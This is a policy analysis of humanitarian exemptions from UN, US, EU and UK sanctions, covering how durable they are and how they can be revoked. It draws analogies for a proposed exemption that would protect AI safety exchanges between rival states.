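Two years was a short time to test the exemption. Debarre (2024), in *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action from the Unintended Effects of Sanctions*, cites one aid organization's view that the Somalia exemption of 2010 had only recently changed behaviour as intended. If banks take more than a decade to adjust, a two-year trial will understate an exemption's benefits, though it can still reveal early abuse. Debarre found no reported evidence that the two-year exemption had led to diversion of aid, and recommended making it permanent. The lack of reports is reassuring, but diversion is hard to detect, so some may have gone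 unreported.

Switzerland and the United States circulated a draft on 21 November 2024 that would extend the exemption indefinitely. Most members agreed, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution Extending the Application of Resolution 2664* (2024). Russia wanted to extend it for only two more years, and asked for stronger language on monitoring and diversion and a passage on national sanctions. Switzerland and the United States added some wording from Resolution 2664, but Russia objected to the second draft under the silence procedure.

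The third draft kept the indefinite extension and included further concessions to Russia on monitoring and abuse. Nobody objected, and the Council adopted the text unanimously as Resolution 2761 on 6 December 2024. India, which had abstained in 2022, was no longer on the Council.

The new wording tightened what the Council expects of aid groups in several places:

- The Council repeated that it is important to monitor how the exemption is used.
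- It referred to reported cases in which ISIL and Al-Qaida had abused non-profit organizations, for example by using them as fronts to raise and move money.
- It asked that the Emergency Relief Coordinator's briefings also cover the effect on the people who receive aid.
- It called on aid groups to use reasonable efforts to "eliminate or in any event minimize" benefits to listed parties. In Resolution 2664 it had asked them only to minimize such benefits.

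The Council still asked only for reasonable efforts, despite the severe word "eliminate", so an unavoidable road toll should remain lawful. The change may affect paperwork more than legality. The Global Observatory expects that aid groups will have to keep investing in data collection and risk management, and warns that this could take time and money away from aid.

Russia got much of the wording it wanted but accepted an exemption with no expiry date. Its representative told the Council that it was "gratifying" to see Russian proposals in the text, according to the UN Security Council's *General issues relating to sanctions* (2024). She also complained that national sanctions still deterred banks and transport companies from handling aid that the Council had allowed. Russia could have ended the exemption for this regime by vetoing the extension. Now that the exemption is permanent, Russia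 would need a new resolution to end it, which any other permanent member could veto.

When the Council made this decision, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an armed group on the ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions list, was leading an offensive in Syria that brought down the government two days later. The Russian representative cited the group in her speech as an example of the danger of abuse, but Russia still voted in favour.

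The expiry date had some uses. Sceptical governments could accept the exemption in 2022 because they knew it would end unless they agreed to renew it, and its supporters had a reason to collect evidence. A fixed review could also have prompted supporters to collect evidence, without putting aid at risk if members disagreed. But it would have reassured the sceptics less, and they had already rejected such a review in 2022.

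### The restored Iran sanctions

The return of UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025 raised a new question about the exemption's reach. In a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, and the Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. The resolution included a "snapback" procedure, which the law firm HFW's *Re-imposition of UN sanctions on Iran* explains. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council that Iran had seriously failed to comply. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief, or the old sanctions would return automatically.

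The negotiators had reversed the usual effect of the veto. Restoring the sanctions required no vote, so Russia and China could not veto it. Britain, France and the United States could veto any resolution that would keep the relief in place.

Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025. In September, a South Korean draft that would have continued the relief won four votes, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, according to The Independent's *UN sanctions on Iran set to return after Security Council vote* (2025). It needed nine votes to pass, so it failed without a veto.

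The sanctions relief had lasted ten years without annual renewal, but one group of governments ended it within a month. An exemption for AI safety exchanges could fail in the same way if any participant could start a countdown to its termination by alleging a breach. Governments make such allegations most readily in a crisis.

The restored measures include the asset freeze from Resolution 1737 of 2006. Neither the Council nor its Iran committee appears to have stated whether the humanitarian exemption covers that freeze, but the wording of Resolution 2664 strongly suggests that it does. If the freeze counts as old, paragraph 1 covers it, because the Council exempted aid from its asset freezes generally and set separate terms only for ISIL and Al-Qaida. If it counts as new or renewed, paragraph 4 covers it, because the Council has made no known decision to exclude Iran.

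Paragraph 4 supports this reading, because in it the Council gave the exemption priority over any earlier resolution that conflicts with it. A strict lawyer might still object that the Iran freeze came back without an exemption. The Albanian Financial Intelligence Agency's *UN Reimposes Sanctions on Iran Following Expiration of Resolution 2231 Process* reproduces a note in which the UN Secretariat told member states that the old resolutions applied again "in the same manner" as before July 2015, when no general humanitarian exemption existed. But the note describes the effect of the old resolutions, and a Secretariat note cannot change the priority the Council gave the exemption.

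Charities in the EU have some further support because the EU added the exemption to its Iran regime in March 2023, as Global Sanctions' *UN Humanitarian Exemption* records. That addition came more than two years before the snapback, so it does not settle how the exemption applies to the restored UN freeze.

Russia and China deny that the freeze exists. In a UN transcript, Russia argues that the old Iran resolutions lost their force in 2015 and that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. Britain, France, Germany and like-minded Council members reply that the snapback was valid and only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions have expired, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

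For a charity, both positions probably lead to the same result under UN law. If Russia and China are right, there is no UN freeze to breach. If they are wrong, the freeze is back, but the exemption most likely applies to it. Either way, the charity still has to comply with national sanctions on Iran.

The dispute has done more damage to the bodies that oversee the exemption. Russia and China blocked the Council's programme of work for March 2026 over a planned briefing by the Iran committee. In August, members had still not agreed who would chair the Council's committees that year, the longest such delay in the Council's history, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026). The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reported that the Iran committee still had no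 chair or panel of experts in September.

The exemption stays in force without any action by the committees, so aid groups can keep relying on it during the deadlock. But a committee that cannot agree on a chair is unlikely to agree on guidance for banks or on adding a charity to the list of providers. The Iran committee could answer the question about its asset freeze by issuing a short notice, but for now it cannot do so.

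No Council decision up to late 2026 is known to have narrowed the exemption, though the evidence is firmer for 2025 than for 2026. For example, Security Council Report's summary of the September 2025 renewal of the Sudan sanctions mentions no exclusion for aid. An exclusion might take only one sentence in a long resolution, so a bank or charity should check the text of each renewal before relying on the exemption.

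## The US general licenses and how they can be revoked

The Security Council needs at least nine votes and no veto to repeal its humanitarian exemption. The United States wrote that exemption into its own sanctions as general licenses, which OFAC can amend or revoke at any time. American charities and banks must follow the US rules, so in practice they depend on the licenses, which are easier to withdraw than the UN exemption.

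### What OFAC permitted in December 2022

OFAC announced the licenses on 20 December 2022, eleven days after the Council adopted Resolution 2664. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Implements Historic Humanitarian Sanctions Exceptions* (2022) describes the United States as the first country to implement the resolution. The licenses fall into four categories:

- Official business of the US government, including work by its grantees and contractors.
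- Official business of certain international organizations, such as the United Nations, the Red Cross bodies, the regional development banks and the vaccine alliance Gavi.
- Humanitarian and other non-commercial work by NGOs.
- Food, medicine and medical devices for people under sanctions, in quantities that suit personal use.

OFAC added these licenses to its sanctions regulations on 21 December through two rules in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. *Addition of General Licenses for the Official Business of the United States* (OFAC 2022, 87 FR 78470) covers government and international-organization business. The other rule (OFAC 2022, 87 FR 78484) contains the licenses for NGOs and for food and medicine. It added the NGO license to 29 parts of the regulations, each dealing with a different set of sanctions.

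The NGO license authorizes transactions "ordinarily incident and necessary" to non-commercial work that directly benefits civilians. Any NGO not itself under the sanctions can use it. The work must fall into one of six categories: humanitarian projects, democracy building, education, non-commercial development, environmental protection, and peacebuilding, which includes conflict prevention.

OFAC went further than the resolution required. It also added the licenses to autonomous US sanctions, such as those on drug traffickers and on Zimbabwe. An NGO needs neither government funding nor a place in a UN relief plan to qualify, so the US license covers privately funded medical charities that the Council's list of providers leaves out. The license also covers a wider range of work, including promoting the rule of law and protecting endangered species, which are unlikely to count as meeting basic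 human needs.

The license is narrower than the resolution on payments, however. It does not cover a transfer that the NGO knows, or has reason to know, is meant for a blocked person, unless the transfer is for taxes, fees, import duties, permits, licenses or public utilities. The charity in the road-toll example can still pay its $50, because a toll is a fee. It could not knowingly rent a warehouse from a listed landlord, even if the only other warehouse were a day's drive from the clinic. Resolution 2664 would allow that rent if the aid depended on it.

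The law firm Steptoe points out that the knowledge test also helps NGOs. US sanctions liability can be strict, so an honest mistake is still a breach. Under this license, an NGO that checked its partners properly but missed a blocked person's involvement may have a defence.

Under guidance issued at the same time, a US bank may process payments for licensed work and rely on the information it has in the ordinary course of business, unless it has reason to know that a payment falls outside the license. Foreign banks may handle the same payments without risking US sanctions. Steptoe still expected banks to stay cautious because the licenses are broad and vague.

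OFAC did not add the new NGO license to its embargoes on Cuba, Iran and North Korea, which are among the strictest US sanctions and already had licenses of their own. Some of those licenses permit less than the new one. The North Korean license does not cover education or non-commercial development, and Steptoe reports that OFAC has in effect required a specific license for most NGO work there because of restrictions on any "partnership" with the government.

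The US general licenses also don't automatically cover new sanctions programs. The two US rules amended only the parts of the regulations that they list, so OFAC has to decide whether to add the licenses when the United States creates a new program. The Security Council's exemption, by contrast, applies to future asset freezes by default. For work outside any general license, OFAC gives priority to humanitarian applications for specific licenses.

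OFAC did not write the license with private AI safety talks in mind. An organizer might argue that such talks count as conflict prevention, or as an "international exchange" under education, but would bear the risk of being wrong. An AI company's own safety team could not use the license, because it covers only non-commercial work by NGOs.

### Why OFAC can act without notice

The licenses rest mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Once the president has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat, the Act lets him regulate or prohibit transactions "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise" (U.S. Code, *Presidential authorities*). Presidents have delegated this power to the Treasury, where OFAC exercises it. OFAC therefore issues licenses under the same power it uses to prohibit transactions, and it needs no vote in Congress for either.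 Casey and Rennack (2024) note in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a Congressional Research Service report, that some people now question whether the Act's oversight provisions are strong enough for powers this broad.

OFAC writes some general licenses into the Code of Federal Regulations and posts others on its website, where they can stay for years. It issued one such license for certain international organizations under its counter-terrorism sanctions in April 2006 and moved it into the regulations only in December 2022. A lawyer may find a license more easily in the regulations, but OFAC can remove it just as freely. OFAC may change or revoke any license "at any time" under the Code's *Amendment, modification, or revocation*, unless another law provides otherwise.

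The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires US agencies to propose a rule, invite public comment and wait before the rule takes effect, but it exempts rules that involve a foreign affairs function. OFAC relied on that exemption in 2022 to add the humanitarian licenses immediately. It can rely on it again to revoke them without inviting public comment or giving aid groups advance notice.

Revocation is not usually retroactive. Under *Reference to amended sections* in the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers the Yemen program, revoking a license does not affect past acts unless OFAC specifies otherwise. If OFAC revoked a license on Tuesday, a payment that a charity made on Monday would remain lawful, but the charity could not pay the next instalment on Wednesday.

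### The Iran suspensions of 2026

OFAC used these powers against Iran in August 2026. In June, the two governments had agreed a memorandum that might have led to wider sanctions relief. On 24 August the Treasury began a campaign of economic pressure instead, and OFAC suspended five general licenses indefinitely. Steptoe's *Treasury Launches New Broad Iran Sanctions Initiative and Expands Secondary Sanctions Risk* explains what people had been able to do under them:

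- Iranians could take part in public conferences, performances and exhibitions in the United States.
- American and Iranian universities could exchange students and carry out academic research together.
- American colleges could work with Iranian students and professors on study programmes outside Iran.
- Families could send personal remittances to and from Iran.
- Athletes and coaches from the two countries could take part in matches and training.

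The suspension took effect the same day, two days before the rule appeared in the Federal Register. OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2026) lists Iran's attacks on US partners, its weapons programs and its disruption of energy markets among its reasons. None of these concerns the conduct of a student or a conference speaker. A temporary license gave people about two weeks, until 8 September, to wind down what they had started.

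One short rule suspended all five licenses, including the three in the regulations and the two issued as separate documents on OFAC's website. It suspended even long-standing licenses, such as the remittance license from 2012 and the academic license from March 2014.

OFAC suspended three more licenses on 8 September (*Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses*, 2026). They covered payments for flying over Iran, refuelling and emergency repairs, and temporary visits by civil aircraft. OFAC also suspended its licensing policy on aircraft safety, a subject on which one might expect even hostile governments to cooperate.

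OFAC did not suspend Iran General License E, which allows NGOs to carry out humanitarian work in the country, in either round of suspensions. The *OFAC general note on GLs authorizing transactions of and related to NGOs* listed it as active in June 2024. But OFAC did withdraw permission for conferences and joint research during this crisis. AI safety exchanges are mostly conferences and joint research, so an ordinary general license may not reliably protect them.

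### Two protections that Congress wrote

Congress has passed two statutory protections for some humanitarian goods, one weak and one strong. The weak one is in IEEPA itself, which bars the president from using the Act to stop donations of articles such as food, clothing and medicine meant to relieve human suffering. But the U.S. Code lets him override this if he determines that the donations would seriously impair his ability to deal with the emergency, that someone has coerced the donor or recipient, or that the donations would endanger US forces in or near hostilities.

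Presidents routinely make such a determination, often in the same executive order that imposes the sanctions. George W. Bush did so in Executive Order 13224 of September 2001, the basis for US sanctions on many terrorist groups. The protection can therefore disappear before an aid group can use it. Even when it applies, it covers only gifts of goods, so it would protect the vaccines on the charity's truck but not the $50 toll.

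In the same section of IEEPA, Congress also exempted the import and export of information and informational materials, including publications and films. The president's three grounds for overriding the exemption for donations do not apply to this one, so IEEPA can protect a published AI safety paper more firmly than donated medicine.

The Trade Sanctions Reform and Export Enhancement Act of 2000 gives exports of food and medicine strong protection. If the president wants to impose a new unilateral sanction on these exports, he must send Congress a report at least 60 days beforehand, and Congress must enact a joint resolution approving it. Even then, under the U.S. Code's *Termination of sanctions* (2023), the sanction ends after two years unless Congress approves an extension. Congress does not appear to have approved any new sanction this way since 2000.

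Under the Act, as under the Security Council's voting rules, inaction preserves the permission. If Congress is too divided to pass the resolution, food and medicine can still be sold. A president can, however, end the permission given by an OFAC license without Congress.

| Protection | Who can end or override it | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| UN humanitarian exemption | The Security Council | Nine votes in favour and no veto |
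| OFAC general license | OFAC | A new rule or notice, which can take effect the same day |
| IEEPA exemption for donations | The president | A determination on one of three grounds |
| The 2000 Act on food and medicine | The president and Congress | A report 60 days ahead, then a joint resolution |

The 2000 Act applies only to "unilateral" sanctions. Under the U.S. Code, a sanction is not unilateral if the Security Council has ordered it, or if the other members of a multilateral regime have agreed to impose substantially equivalent measures. The Act also has not removed the need for licenses when a listed group is involved. OFAC issued special licenses for food and medicine in Yemen each time the United States listed the Houthis as terrorists, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought the Act already kept that trade lawful.

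### The Houthi designations as a test

The Houthis, also called Ansarallah, are an armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, including the capital. The United States has used two terrorist designations against them. The Specially Designated Global Terrorist designation freezes a group's assets under Executive Order 13224. The Foreign Terrorist Organization designation is made under an immigration statute, and people who support a group with this designation can be prosecuted under a separate law.

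The first Trump administration listed the Houthis in both ways on 19 January 2021, its last full day in office. OFAC issued four general licenses the same day, for US government business, international organizations, NGO work in Yemen, and exports of food and medicine. On 25 January, under President Biden, OFAC added a fifth that allowed all dealings with the group until 26 February. The Charity & Security Network, an American group that works on the legal problems of nonprofits, opposed the designation because it expected harm to Yemeni civilians. It still called the licenses "significant and meaningful" for aid work.

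The State Department revoked both designations of the Houthis on 16 February 2021, and OFAC revoked all five licenses that day. Aid groups could continue their work because the prohibition had also ended. But OFAC had tied the licenses to these designations, so if the government listed the Houthis again, aid groups would have no permission until OFAC issued new licenses. OFAC did not publish the texts of the five licenses in the Federal Register until June 2024, in its *Publication of Global Terrorism Sanctions Regulations and Foreign Terrorist Organization Sanctions Regulations*.

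In January 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would list the Houthis again, this time only as a Specially Designated Global Terrorist, with effect from 16 February. The December 2022 licenses were already in the regulations, so US agencies, UN bodies and NGOs did not have to wait for OFAC to issue new ones for their work.

Aid groups told the Treasury that they also depended on ordinary commerce. OFAC responded with five more licenses, listed in the U.S. Treasury Department's *Under Secretary Brian Nelson’s Roundtable with Humanitarian Groups on Ansrallah (“Houthis”) Designation* (2024). They covered food and medicine, telecommunications and mail, personal remittances, refined petroleum, and the running of ports and airports. The standing license for food and medicine covers only personal quantities for blocked individuals, so it would not have been enough for a country that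 imports food in bulk.

On 4 March 2025, under the second Trump administration, the State Department also listed the Houthis as a Foreign Terrorist Organization. OFAC revised the Yemen licenses the next day, with these results:

| Permission | After 5 March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Standing licenses for US government business, international organizations, NGOs, and food and medicine for personal use | Unchanged |
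| Trade in food and medicine, personal remittances, foreign diplomatic missions | Kept, and extended to the rules on Foreign Terrorist Organizations |
| Telecommunications | Allowed within Yemen, but no longer to or from Yemen |
| Ports and airports | Kept, except for imports and exports of refined petroleum |
| Refined petroleum | Ended, except for unloading by 4 April cargo loaded before 5 March |

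OFAC also withdrew its guidance on sending aid and critical goods to Yemen.

The standing licenses remained in force after a much harsher designation, but aid groups still lost some of the commerce they relied on. A charity in Houthi territory could still buy diesel for its clinic's generator, but the general licenses no longer covered companies that imported diesel for general sale through a Houthi-run port. If those companies stopped importing it, the charity might find no diesel to buy.

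OFAC may have kept the standing licenses because they apply to terrorist groups in many countries, and revoking them would have disrupted aid far from Yemen. But it could have excluded the Houthis by adding one sentence. It also kept some licenses that applied only to Yemen, including those for food and remittances. OFAC seems to have cared more about what each license allowed than about whether it was in the regulations or on the website. The Iran suspensions fit this explanation, since OFAC suspended licenses for conferences and academic exchanges both in the regulations and on the website.

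The standing licenses appear to have remained in force through at least 20 November 2026. *Latest Research System Updates* (2026), a sanctions research service's running list of OFAC actions, shows no revocation of them up to that date. The list gives little more than titles, so a small amendment could go unnoticed. OFAC also reorganized some parts of its regulations in October. An NGO should read the current text for its own program before it sends money.

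### The criminal law on material support

An OFAC license lifts only the sanctions that OFAC administers. A separate criminal statute makes it an offence to knowingly give "material support or resources" to a Foreign Terrorist Organization. The term covers money, goods, training and expert advice, with an exception for medicine. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the government could apply the statute even to people who wanted to teach listed groups how to resolve disputes peacefully. The NGO license covers peacebuilding, so such teaching could be lawful under the sanctions and still be a crime under the statute.

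When the Houthis were first listed in 2021, the Charity & Security Network explained that Congress has not authorized the executive branch to license conduct that breaks the material-support law. Lawyers had generally understood this to be why OFAC was reluctant to license dealings with Foreign Terrorist Organizations. OFAC did issue such licenses for Yemen, presumably after the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute anyone who kept to the terms. The legal experts the network cites regarded prosecution as a theoretical risk but said a written assurance would help.

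The statute lets the secretary of state, with the attorney general's agreement, approve training, personnel or expert advice for a listed group, and nobody can then be prosecuted for providing it. This power does not cover money, so a charity that pays a toll to the Houthis has to trust that prosecutors will respect the OFAC license.

The March 2025 designation of the Houthis put aid groups in Yemen at legal risk again. Their license to work there did not change, but the material-support law once more applied to dealings with the Houthis. OFAC reminded them in its guidance that its licenses do not exempt anyone from other laws.

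The State Department is unlikely to list an AI laboratory in a rival country as a terrorist organization. But export controls could leave a safety researcher in a similar position, where they have an OFAC license for a joint test but no permission to send the model.

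## The EU exemptions and their review dates

The EU needs the agreement of all 27 member states to change its sanctions, so no government can repeal an exemption alone, whereas OFAC can suspend a license in a day without asking any other government. But if an EU exemption needs renewal, one member state can end it by refusing to extend it. The humanitarian exemption for the EU's terrorist list expires on 22 February 2027 unless all member states agree to extend it.

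### How the EU added the exemption in four stages

Before Resolution 2664, EU governments usually made aid groups apply for a derogation. In *Unblocking aid*, Huvé, Moulin and Ferraro (2024), all advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross, count only three humanitarian exemptions from EU asset freezes before then. They say the officials who designed the sanctions doubted that the measures did much harm to aid and feared that exemptions would help listed parties obtain money.

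The EU started adding the humanitarian exemption on 14 February 2023, with six regimes that carry out UN sanctions without adding EU targets. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2023/331* (2023) covers Somalia, the Central African Republic, Yemen, Haiti, Iraq, and suspects in the assassination of the former Lebanese prime minister Rafiq Hariri. EU governments had little choice at this stage, because the UN resolution binds them.

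On 31 March 2023 the EU extended the humanitarian exemption to its own targets in mixed regimes, where it adds names to the UN's list. These include the regimes for North Korea, Libya, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Resolution 2664 required the exemption only for the UN's targets. Without the extension, a charity in eastern Congo could have lawfully paid a road toll to a commander on the UN's list but broken the law by paying one listed only by the EU.

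In spring 2023 governments discussed a single exemption for all the EU's autonomous regimes but could not reach consensus, so they decided to examine each regime separately. They then renewed several without an exemption. In October they included a standing exemption in new sanctions on Niger and Sudan, and on 27 November they added one to ten existing regimes. Agence Europe's *EU introduces humanitarian exemptions in 10 autonomous sanctions regimes* lists them as Bosnia-Herzegovina, Burundi, Guinea, Lebanon, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Tunisia, Venezuela, Zimbabwe and cyber-attacks. According to Huvé and colleagues, 27 of the EU's 39 regimes had an exemption modelled on Resolution 2664 by the end of the year.

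Of these ten regimes, the one on cyber-attacks is the closest to AI. But its exemption covers only humanitarian assistance and basic human needs, so a laboratory could not use it to pay a listed company for a joint security test.

The EU extended humanitarian exemptions to its terrorist list last, on 19 February 2024. It created this list after the attacks of September 2001 and keeps it separate from the UN list for ISIL and Al-Qaida. The list includes Hamas and the Kurdistan Workers' Party.

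### Who can use the exemption, and who must apply

In the autonomous regimes and the terrorist list, the EU copied the Security Council's list of aid providers and added three groups:

- Holders of the EU Humanitarian Partnership Certificate, which the European Commission grants to NGOs that it has vetted as aid partners.
- Organizations that a member state certifies or recognizes under its own procedures.
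- Member states' specialized agencies, such as a national development agency.

A medical charity that is funded by private donations and works outside the UN's plans can therefore qualify if it obtains the certificate or national recognition. As the text is worded, recognition by one member state is enough, whereas a UN sanctions committee can add a provider only by consensus. Governments could certify AI safety institutes in the same way before a crisis, so that a bank could check the certificate during one without judging the research.

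For the mixed regimes, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2023/720* (2023) leaves certificate holders off the list of exempt organisations. A UN committee may instead approve "appropriate other actors" for dealings with the UN's targets, and EU governments may do so for the EU's own targets. A charity that qualifies only through the certificate can therefore rely on the exemption in Myanmar but may need permission for the same work in Congo.

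The Council of the EU's *Council Decision amending certain Council Decisions concerning restrictive measures* (2023), which covers the ten autonomous regimes, lets organizations outside the list apply to the national authority for a derogation. The authority may attach conditions. If, within five working days, it does not refuse, ask for information or announce that it needs more time, the derogation counts as granted. The member state then has four weeks to inform the other governments and the Commission.

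Under this rule, an application is approved automatically if the authority does not respond, whereas a single objection in the UN committee on North Korea can hold up an application indefinitely. But the authority can prevent automatic approval by asking one question. A charity may also find it hard to prove to its bank that silence meant approval. The European Commission (2022) describes an authorization as giving aid groups "a formal indication of the scope of the permitted activities", and a charity that hears nothing has no such document.

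The European Commission's *Humanitarian exceptions*, a guide for aid groups, explains that a group applying for a derogation must prove beforehand that it meets the conditions. A group using an exemption must be able to prove afterwards that it met them, if an authority checks.

### Narrower exemptions for Russia and its allies

The EU's humanitarian exemption is narrower in its sanctions over Russia's war against Ukraine. In April 2022 it added an exemption to its asset freeze on people and organizations that undermine Ukraine's territorial integrity. According to Better Regulation's *Article 2a* (2022), organizations can use it only if they are "pillar-assessed", meaning that the Commission has approved their financial controls, and have signed a partnership agreement with the EU. The money must also serve "exclusively humanitarian purposes in Ukraine", so the exemption doesn't cover a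 charity helping Ukrainian refugees inside Russia. Organizations that don't qualify can ask a national authority for a specific or general authorization.

The EU adopted similarly narrow exemptions in 2023 for its sanctions on people who destabilize Moldova and on Iran's military support for Russia. Huvé and colleagues report that these exemptions benefit mostly UN agencies and the Red Cross bodies, and exclude major NGOs that Resolution 2664 covers. In November 2023, the EU broadened the exemptions in ten other regimes. For these two, as well as the Belarus regime and the Ukraine-related asset freeze, it added only a requirement to review their existing exceptions.

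Some regimes had no exemption at the start of 2024. One was the global human rights regime, which lets the EU list people anywhere for serious abuses. Under that regime, aid groups had to rely on a derogation.

EU governments have thus been most cautious about the sanctions closest to their own security. They would probably be as cautious about an AI safety exemption for Russia, although they already exempt some nuclear safety and space work from the Russia sanctions. If each sanctions regime set its own terms, the exemptions might be narrowest for the rivals with whom contact is most fragile.

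### Which exemptions expire

The terms on which the EU adopted its exemptions differ in how often governments must review them and whether they end automatically:

| Exemption | Required review | End date |
|---|---|---|
| UN-based regimes, February 2023 | None | None |
| Mixed regimes, March 2023 | None | None, except at first for ISIL and Al-Qaida |
| Ten autonomous regimes, November 2023 | At least every 12 months | None |
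| Ukraine-related asset freeze, April 2022 | At least every 12 months, since November 2023 | None |
| Terrorist list, February 2024 | At least every 24 months, since January 2025 | 22 February 2027 |

In the ten autonomous regimes, any member state, the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief can also demand an urgent review after "a fundamental change in circumstances". A government that dislikes the exemption can use this right to force a debate during a crisis, but the exemption stays in force if the other governments disagree.

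The EU's humanitarian exemption from its ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions copied the Security Council's two-year trial, but it would end on 9 December 2024 only if the Security Council did not extend the UN exemption. The Security Council extended it in time, but the Council of the EU did not delete the date until 18 February 2025, in *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/336* (2025). This condition kept the EU exemption valid for the ten weeks in between without an EU vote, though bank staff who noticed only the date might have thought it had expired.

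The exemption for Syria was less secure. In February 2023 the EU exempted a wide range of aid work there from its autonomous sanctions, but only for six months. By January 2024 it had renewed the exemption twice, extending it to 1 June 2024.

### The terrorist-list exemption

In February 2024, EU governments first exempted aid from the terrorist-list sanctions for 12 months, to 22 February 2025. They may have been cautious because Hamas had attacked Israel four months earlier. On 30 January 2025, they extended the exemption by two years. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/205* (2025) also changed the interval between reviews from 12 months to 24.

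In February 2026 the EU rewrote the rules for its terrorist list, adding a travel ban and allowing itself to list the leaders and associates of groups already on the list. Member governments could have made the humanitarian exemption permanent in the same text, but they kept its expiry date of 22 February 2027. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have extended the exemption.

The new *Council Decision (CFSP) 2026/455* appears to contain a numbering mistake about this date. The humanitarian exemption is Article 2(10), but the end date applies to Article 2(8), which covers payments that listed parties owe under old contracts. Read literally, the decision leaves the humanitarian exemption with no end date. A charity should not rely on that reading, because *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/456*, which binds charities and banks directly, clearly applies the date to the humanitarian exemption.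 The Council of the EU's web page *Sanctions against terrorism*, reviewed in May 2026, gives the same date.

Neither the asset freeze nor the derogation has an end date, so if governments let the exemption expire, the freeze will continue, but aid groups could still apply for permission. Suppose an NGO in Gaza has to pay a fee to a Hamas-run office. On Monday 22 February 2027, it could pay without permission. On Tuesday it would have to apply to a national authority, and if it heard nothing, it could pay about a week later. But every other aid group that had relied on the exemption would need permission at the same time, and overloaded officials might reply that they needed longer.

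The exemption is also relevant to more payments than it was in 2024, because the list now includes the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces with large business interests. An aid group in Iran may therefore have to deal with a listed party when it buys ordinary supplies.

Under the 2026 regulation, someone who breaches the asset freeze is not liable if they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were doing so. A bank that wrongly blocks a payment in good faith is also not liable, unless someone proves that it was negligent. A cautious bank therefore risks little by refusing a payment that the exemption allows.

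### What unanimity does

Any of the 27 EU governments can block a sanctions decision by voting against it, but not by abstaining. At the Security Council, only five members have a veto. One EU government's veto would keep the Myanmar exemption in place even if the other 26 wanted to end it, but would end the terrorist-list exemption even if the other 26 wanted to extend it.

The opponent could also ask for concessions on an unrelated matter in return for its vote, and the others would have to give way or let the exemption lapse. They could not threaten to let the asset freeze lapse too, since it does not need renewal.

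By contrast, the EU's autonomous sanctions on ISIL and Al-Qaida expire unless governments agree to renew them, while the humanitarian exemption has no end date. *EU extends sanctions against ISIL and Al-Qaeda through 2027* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that governments renewed the sanctions in October 2026 for one year, to 31 October 2027.

EU governments have recently begun to renew some sanctions for longer. In September 2026 they extended the Ukraine-related listings by three years, to 22 September 2029 (Council of the EU, *Ukraine's territorial integrity*, 2026). On 1 December they renewed the framework for human rights sanctions for five years, although the listings under it run only to 8 December 2027 (Council of the EU, *Human Rights*, 2026). Fewer renewals mean fewer chances for a government to demand a weaker exemption in return for its vote, or for supporters of aid to demand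 a broader one. The narrow exemption for Ukraine could therefore stay narrow for years.

The EU can grant some permissions without unanimity. Under the 2026 decision, a member state can propose to let a listed person enter for certain intergovernmental meetings. The permission takes effect unless another member state objects within two working days. If one does, a qualified majority (a weighted majority of member states) can still approve it. Drafters of an AI safety exemption could use a similar procedure for visits by listed scientists. It is less clear that the EU treaties would let governments renew a whole exemption by majority vote.

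### The British route

Britain implemented Resolution 2664 in February 2023 without needing any other country's agreement. Ministers used one set of regulations to add the exemption to many existing sanctions regimes, including those on Somalia, Libya and Yemen. In its explanatory memorandum, the UK government (2023) presents the change as a way to meet Britain's obligations under the resolution. Global Sanctions reports that by September 2024 the exemption covered seven UN regimes and twelve that combine UN and British measures. It did not cover purely British regimes, such as the one on Russia.

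A British minister can create an exemption faster than the EU's 27 governments can, but a later minister could remove it with new regulations. Removing the humanitarian exemption for targets of UN sanctions would breach Britain's obligations to the Security Council, whereas no such obligation would protect a British exemption for AI safety exchanges.

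## What aid groups and banks have done with the exemption

Even where the exemption covers a road toll, a charity needs a bank to send the money, a trader to sell the fuel and a donor to fund the work, and the law doesn't oblige any of them to help. Most evidence on how they have responded comes from aid groups. It suggests that access improved in some places, but some early gains with banks did not last.

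### Early gains and a relapse

The International Peace Institute, a New York think tank, held a closed meeting with aid groups, governments, UN officials and independent experts on 14 November 2023. One organization reported that banks had investigated 44 percent fewer of its payments than in the same period of 2022, according to the institute's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action in UN Sanctions and Counterterrorism Regimes* (2023). Outsiders cannot check this figure because the speakers were anonymous. In Libya, some money-transfer companies that had refused to serve aid groups began to accept their payments.

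Debarre's 2024 study for the institute draws on interviews, two more roundtables and the 2023 meeting. Ireland, which had co-drafted the resolution, paid for the study. The Norwegian Refugee Council, a large aid organization, told the institute that bank investigations of its payments had fallen by 40 percent. CSIS's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action* dates the fall to the first nine months after the resolution. The council may be the organization that reported 44 percent, so the two figures might not be independent.

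By November 2023, the Norwegian Refugee Council was reporting a 300 percent rise in de-risking. Debarre describes this as a rise in "de-risking practices", which may not be the same measure as investigations. If both of the group's figures did count investigations, 100 investigations would have fallen to 60 and then risen to 240. The Security Council had not changed the exemption in the meantime, so something else must have caused the rise. Debarre thinks the likely causes were the external environment and some correspondent banks, which pass on international payments for other banks.

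Some gains were more concrete:

- In Yemen, one organization got its blocked payments released by explaining the exemption to the bank's head of compliance. Another found it easier to hire medicine suppliers and transporters.
- In the Sahel, a donor signed a funding agreement that the recipient considered unthinkable without an exemption.
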